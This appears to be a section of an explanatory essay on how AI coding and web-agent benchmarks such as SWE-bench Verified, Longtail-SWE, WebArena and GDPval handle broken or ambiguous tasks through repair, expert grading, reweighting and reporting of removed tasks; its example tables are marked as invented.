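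One task comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project to create a web page for every book. The problem statement specifies Google Books as a fallback when Amazon has no information about a book. The requirements limit the fallback to requests that contain two particular settings. They also include the name of the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file to put it in. No agent could have worked out all of this from the problem statement.

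Many of the repaired tasks were still faulty. In 2026, OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A review of each flagged task by five software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

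Some tests still required details missing from the instructions, even though the added requirements were supposed to prevent this. Other tasks had instructions that contradicted the tests. In one, agents had to convert a table of contents to Markdown. The examples in the prompt had one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the prompt exactly would fail. Writing more detailed instructions creates more chances for mistakes, and a wrong detail can do more harm than a missing one because an agent has no reason to look for an alternative.

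The 30% figure could be too low or too high. OpenAI did not examine the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so it may have missed faults there. But some of the tasks it called broken were evidently passable. About 30 of the 200 that the agents identified had low-coverage tests, which leaves 170 where correct work should have failed. If no agent could pass those, the highest possible score would be 76.7%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. They must have passed at least 26 of the 170, whether by guessing, by remembering the fix, or because the task was fairer than it looked.

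#### Using agents' attempts to guide repairs

Dobrovolskii and colleagues repaired tasks for Longtail-SWE by watching agents attempt them. A language model first sorted 3,261 candidates by type of fault. An earlier version of their pipeline would have kept only the 1,096 that looked sound. This version also kept 1,408 whose tests needed names or values missing from the description, and 136 whose tests might depend on incidental choices in the developer's code. They discarded the rest, including tasks that relied on images or unavailable outside information.

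An agent then attempted each task that could be made to run. A judge model compared the attempt with the instructions, the reference solution and the tests, and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. If the task was at fault, a repair model could add clarifications below the original description or change the tests, but not the reference solution. This cycle continued until three judge models had accepted the task. The harder tasks took 4.2 rounds of repair on average.

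The repairs made some tests more lenient and others stricter. One task was to make a program accept a newer kind of text string alongside an older kind. The original tests also required the program to convert the older strings, which nobody had asked for, and all three of Claude Opus 5.5's patches failed until the repair removed that requirement. Another task was to remove certain code throughout a large project. The original tests accepted a patch that had missed five places, but the repaired tests rejected it.

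Only 68 of the final 202 tasks would have survived the earlier pipeline. Dobrovolskii and colleagues also cite the release notes of SWE-bench Multilingual, whose builders observed that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favours small code changes. Reference solutions in that benchmark add 29 lines on average, compared with 415 in Longtail-SWE. The difference can't all be due to repair, because Dobrovolskii and colleagues also gave priority to large changes and later dropped many easy tasks. They don't report whether the 134 recovered tasks were harder than the other 68.

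Repair also limits the harm from judges' false alarms. To check the judges, two engineers examined 65 tasks and eventually agreed that 51 were faulty. The judges caught 49 of those but also rejected seven of the 14 sound ones. Screening with these judges would discard half of the sound tasks, whereas in a repair cycle a false alarm mostly leads to some unnecessary editing.

That editing takes a lot of compute. On average, an initial audit used 2.8 million tokens, a judgement 0.7 million and a repair 3.3 million. With one judgement and one repair in each of 4.2 rounds, a task would need about 20 million tokens, before counting any agent's attempts to solve it. The editing also still needs people, who find the work difficult. Before discussing their answers, the two engineers agreed on only 40 of the 65 tasks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, which is barely better than chance.

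#### Keeping every task

WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, has 812 tasks. *WebArena Verified* audited all of them, clarifying ambiguous instructions and repairing faulty grading without dropping any. The repairs reduced false negatives (correct work marked as wrong) by about 11% for the one agent tested. Since every task remains, the audit can't have changed the mix of long and short tasks, but it could still have made individual tasks easier by adding detail.

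The builders repaired the tasks before selecting a harder subset. According to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, they estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents and took the hardest in each category, usually up to three. (The subset has 258 tasks in this documentation but 137 in the paper's abstract.) Repairing the tasks first reduces the risk of mistaking broken tasks for hard ones, although tasks with faults the audit missed are still more likely to be selected.

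*A Matter of TASTE* takes a similar approach to newly generated tasks. Its system first writes an easy, unambiguous version and checks that an agent can complete it when given partial hints about the solution. The system makes the task harder only after it passes this check, for example by making the simulated user less cooperative or adding misleading database records. An agent's success with hints is evidence that the task has a reachable solution, but the hints may supply information that the instructions should have included.

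It also matters who repairs the tasks. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a web agent whose developers corrected WebArena tasks themselves before testing the agent on them. The corrections ranged from spelling mistakes to wrong reference answers, such as an order count of 24 that should have been 21. These corrections may all be right, but developers are more likely to notice faults in tasks that their own agent fails. The developers therefore also ran the agent without their manual fixes, and anyone who repairs a benchmark and competes on it should do the same.

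### When full instructions remove the hard part

Adding information to a task can also remove the reason for including the task. *SWE-Bench Pro* acknowledges that its scores reflect how well models implement a change given significant detail, not how well they resolve ambiguity. *SLR-Eval* (2026) calls the former ability "implementation-level reasoning". In the Open Library task, an agent doesn't have to decide where the fallback code belongs, because the requirements name the file.

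In *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu describes a dispute over a photosynthesis task. Agents had to write a program that models how a leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water. When a reviewer asked whether the task was fair, Wu had an AI agent test the reference solution with other constants and equations that a plant scientist could defend. Some of these alternatives failed the hidden tests badly.

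Wu revised the instructions to name the family of models that the program should reproduce, so that an agent would have no good reason to choose a different model. The revision left out the constants and equations, which an agent with internet access could look up. Wu refused to supply the constants because a scientist would have to find them in the literature, and because current agents can easily write the program once they have every number.

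The constants are in published papers, so finding them is part of the work. In the scikit-learn task, by contrast, the exact wording of the warning was in a discussion that the agent couldn't see. Even an expert could only have guessed it, so adding it to the instructions would reduce the role of luck without making the task require less skill.

Naming the model makes the photosynthesis task fair only if experts who know that model would choose constants close enough to pass the tests. Wu planned to rerun the agents, but further failures wouldn't show whether the task is fair, since agents fail both hard and unfair tasks. A better check would be to give the new instructions to two plant physiologists who hadn't seen the reference solution and see whether their programs pass.

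### Accepting more than one correct result

When instructions allow several good answers, a builder can change the grading to accept them and leave the instructions alone. If the answers are simple, a program can often do this grading. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent has to report monthly order counts. One agent may write "Jan" and another "January", so the grading software converts both to the same form before comparing them with the reference answer. It does the same for dates, currencies and web addresses.

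The software also checks what the agent did on the website. In the original benchmark, an agent that had to find some information could pass just by opening the right page. The revised grading is more flexible about format, but it requires the agent to return the information.

People can handle cases that no rule anticipates, provided they follow a consistent standard of evidence. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes how reviewers regraded failed runs on 165 web tasks. They accepted differently worded answers and harmless extra text, but not half-completed forms or answers that the agent had inferred without evidence from the page. They sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer. But the rules cover only failures, so they share the bias of other one-sided audits. The reviewers also corrected only the four sets of runs with GPT-5.5, so its corrected scores can't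 fairly be compared with the uncorrected scores in the other six sets.

#### Expert reviewers

Neither approach works well for a business plan or a slide presentation. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. To grade 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. They could prefer either one or call it a tie, so a model didn't have to match a reference solution.

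Each comparison took over an hour. Every model produced three answers to each task, and three experts graded each answer, which makes

$$220 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}980$$

comparisons per model. That is about a year of full-time work. At an assumed $60 an hour, it would cost roughly $120,000 to grade one model, and the next model would cost as much again. OpenAI, which created GDPval, describes this kind of grading as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

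Experts also disagree. Two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they guessed between two equally likely verdicts. If each comparison has a correct verdict and each expert independently finds it with probability $a$, two experts agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so 71% agreement implies that $a$ is about 82%. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, which is one reason to pay for several.

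At 82% accuracy, single verdicts would also make models look more alike than they are. A model that truly did better than the human on 80% of tasks would score about 69%, and one that did so on 60% would score about 56%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, so telling the two apart takes more tasks. Adding graders won't remove all disagreement, because some of it reflects legitimate differences of taste.

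Patwardhan and colleagues trained a cheaper automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, but they don't consider it a full substitute for the experts. In a later study of the same tasks, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three inexpensive language models agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of comparisons. That agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since the models could share a bias toward polished formatting, for instance, and miss the same errors.

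Software maintainers aren't much more consistent. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. METR uses this baseline to adjust agents' scores, but its confidence intervals leave out the baseline's standard error of about seven points. If the baseline were one standard error higher, an agent's adjusted rate of 50% would fall to about 45%, and if it were one standard error lower, the rate would rise to about 56%.

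Expert grading solves only part of the problem, because a grader can recognise an unexpected good answer but can't tell an agent what the user wanted. GDPval's tasks still needed precise instructions, and experts reviewed each task five times on average. Patwardhan and colleagues list this precision as a limitation, since people at work often have to find out what the task is. Expert grading is most valuable when the goal is clear but no program can check the quality of the work.

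### Reweighting the surviving tasks

Reweighting needs no new tasks or graders. It gives more weight to the kinds of task that the screen removed most often, as pollsters do for groups who rarely answer. The weight for difficulty level $d$ is

$$w_d = \frac{\text{share of tasks at level } d \text{ before the screen}}{\text{share of tasks at level } d \text{ after the screen}} .$$

The table shows the weights for SWE-bench Verified, calculated from the published shares, and an invented agent's solve rates.

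| Estimated time to fix | Weight | Points that one task adds to the score | Agent's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 0.63 | 0.13 | 90% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1.02 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2.3 | 0.46 | 45% |
| Over 4 hours | 4.7 | 0.93 | 33% |

This agent's ordinary score is 78%, and its reweighted score is 72%. The shift towards short tasks added the extra six points. Reweighting wouldn't return GPT-4o's score to the original 16%, because it corrects the mix of tasks without bringing back the impossible ones.

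The price is lower precision, since a few long tasks now have a large influence. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{500^2}{639} \approx 390 .$$

Losing the equivalent of 110 tasks is tolerable. The bigger problem is that three tasks represent all those over four hours, so one lucky pass would raise the score by nearly a full point. Combining the two longest levels would give all 45 tasks over an hour a weight of about 2.5 and increase the effective sample to roughly 400, but it would no longer distinguish a two-hour task from a two-day task.

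Reweighting assumes that an agent would solve repaired versions of the removed tasks as often as it solves surviving tasks at the same time level. That may be wrong, since the screen could also have removed the harder tasks within each level.

Suppose the invented agent's true solve rate on the removed tasks that take over an hour was 30%, not 45%. The screen removed about 88% of all tasks that long, so the agent's solve rate across all of them would be about 32%. The correct overall score would then be about 69%, three points below the reweighted score, so reweighting would have removed only part of the bias.

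A builder could weight by other features in addition to time, such as patch size and project. This makes the assumption more plausible, because it compares removed tasks with kept tasks that are more like them. But it also divides 45 long tasks into very small groups, and some kinds of task may have no kept examples, in which case weighting can't represent them.

Reweighting has little effect once agents solve nearly every task. *SLR-Eval* cites a score of 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. At that level, an agent does about equally well on short and long tasks, so changing the proportion of each hardly affects the score. Reweighting is more useful for older results and for newer benchmarks on which long tasks are still much harder.

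### Reporting what the screen removed

Reweighting requires difficulty ratings for the rejected tasks as well as the ones kept. Most builders could publish this information in a small table, like the one below for an invented benchmark with 400 candidate tasks.

| Type of task | Candidates | Removed for unclear instructions | Removed for invalid tests | Kept | Survival rate | Solved, of those kept | Solved, of the unclear ones |
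|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bug fixes | 160 | 16 | 24 | 120 | 75% | 96 (80%) | 10 (63%) |
| Short features | 80 | 12 | 18 | 50 | 63% | 35 (70%) | 6 (50%) |
| Long bug fixes | 80 | 20 | 28 | 32 | 40% | 16 (50%) | 7 (35%) |
| Long features | 80 | 26 | 34 | 20 | 25% | 8 (40%) | 5 (19%) |
| **All** | **400** | **74** | **104** | **222** | **56%** | **155 (70%)** | **28 (38%)** |

Without the table, a reader would see only the 70%. The survival rates show that the screen kept three quarters of the short bug fixes but only one quarter of the long features. Weighting the four solve rates by the number of candidates gives

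$$0.4 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 64\% ,$$

so the shift in the mix was worth about six points. The table also warns against reading much into the 40% on long features, which comes from 20 tasks and has a standard error of 11 points.

A builder can use the reasons for removal to choose a remedy. 34 long features were removed for invalid tests and 26 for unclear instructions. Rewriting the tests for those 34 would recover more long features than any other single repair, without telling the agent anything new.

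The last column needs different grading from the rest. Testing unclear tasks against one developer's interpretation would reward guessing, so the agent in this example can question a simulated user before starting. The 38% therefore measures something different from the 70%, and their average would have no clear meaning. Two agents with the same score on clear tasks might differ widely on unclear ones, which would matter to someone choosing an agent for everyday use.

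#### Who already publishes this

Several teams publish parts of such a table. Badertdinov and colleagues label the faults in each SWE-rebench V2 task and let users decide which tasks to exclude. They also compared clean and flagged tasks with similar languages and sizes of change. Five models solved 14% to 28% of the clean tasks on the first attempt, but only 0% to 6% of the flagged ones. Because the two groups had changes of similar size, size is unlikely to explain the gap. They also report how many candidates remained after each stage, starting from 29.5 million pull requests.

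Dobrovolskii and colleagues give similar counts for Longtail-SWE, broken down by programming language for one stage, and release the original descriptions and tests alongside the repaired ones. WebArena-Verified includes both the original and revised task files, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. ServiceNow also gives each task a revision number and records which version of the tasks and the grading software produced a result. Readers can then tell whether a score rose because an agent improved or because somebody edited the tasks. For individual runs, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* lists the original grade, the corrected grade and the rule behind each correction.

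None of these teams appears to publish the share of tasks that survive filtering at each difficulty level. One obstacle is that builders may rate difficulty only for the tasks they keep. Estimating how long a task would take adds little work to a review, but somebody has to ask for the estimate before the task is discarded, because a reviewer who has already studied the task can make it with far less effort than a newcomer could later.
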